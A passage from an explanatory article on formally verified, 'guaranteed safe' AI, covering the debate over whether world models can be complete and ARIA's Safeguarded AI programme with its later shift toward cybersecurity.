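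Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as the high ones society already demands of critical infrastructure, because AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they say, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They argue that their approaches could plausibly provide such evidence while the systems stay competitive with ones that have no guarantees.

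*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities, including verified world models, systems built from smaller verified components, and programs that extract an AI system's knowledge into verified code. Such extraction would work only for some knowledge. For example, a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not how she recognises her mother's face. The *Consensus* also describes sound world models as still hard to build.

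Critics concentrate on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the three-part scheme moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people worked directly on threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't give us such a system for the real world. He writes that engineers have known such practical limits for decades, and he expects no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

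One possible answer is that a world model, like a hybrid automaton, is allowed to include too much as long as it omits nothing that matters. This works in the bounded models of traffic because a few physical limits cover everything another car can do. An AI system that sets the output of power stations might have a comparable list of limits. No one has such a list for a system that advises people, whose effects depend on what those people decide to do. Working out what that system's world model must contain would still require the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

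*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision in which agents learn a predictive model of the world, refine it as they act, build a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and correct both when reality deviates. The proposal combines monitoring and learning and has the limits of both. In particular, an agent can correct for a deviation only after it happens. A learned model can also predict almost every second of driving correctly and still miss the moment when the crate falls. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on, since its errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

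According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no single verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a safety policy if the cases can be arbitrarily complex. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the case. Like the undecidability of reachability, this limit does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

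The British research funder ARIA has tried to put the idea into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to check other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's three technical areas were tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to build the models, and real-world applications.

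In November 2025, ARIA stopped the main funding round for the programme's machine-learning area, because commercial models were progressing so rapidly that the programme's leaders were convinced many of the capabilities it was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. In 2026, ARIA moved the focus of the applications from machines in the physical world to cybersecurity. The programme's revised thesis now centres on tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artefacts.

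These changes favour writing software and proofs, the parts of the scheme that AI is making cheaper. The move to cybersecurity also makes the world model easier to write, because people design the interfaces between a program and its surroundings. The scheme still assumes that the model is complete, however, and attackers look for whatever the designers left out. ARIA's theory teams still have the broader task of finding mathematical languages that can overapproximate many different domains. Farrell and colleagues reported in June 2026 that assurance remains unresolved for autonomous machines in the physical world, and they list modelling an unpredictable environment among the main difficulties.
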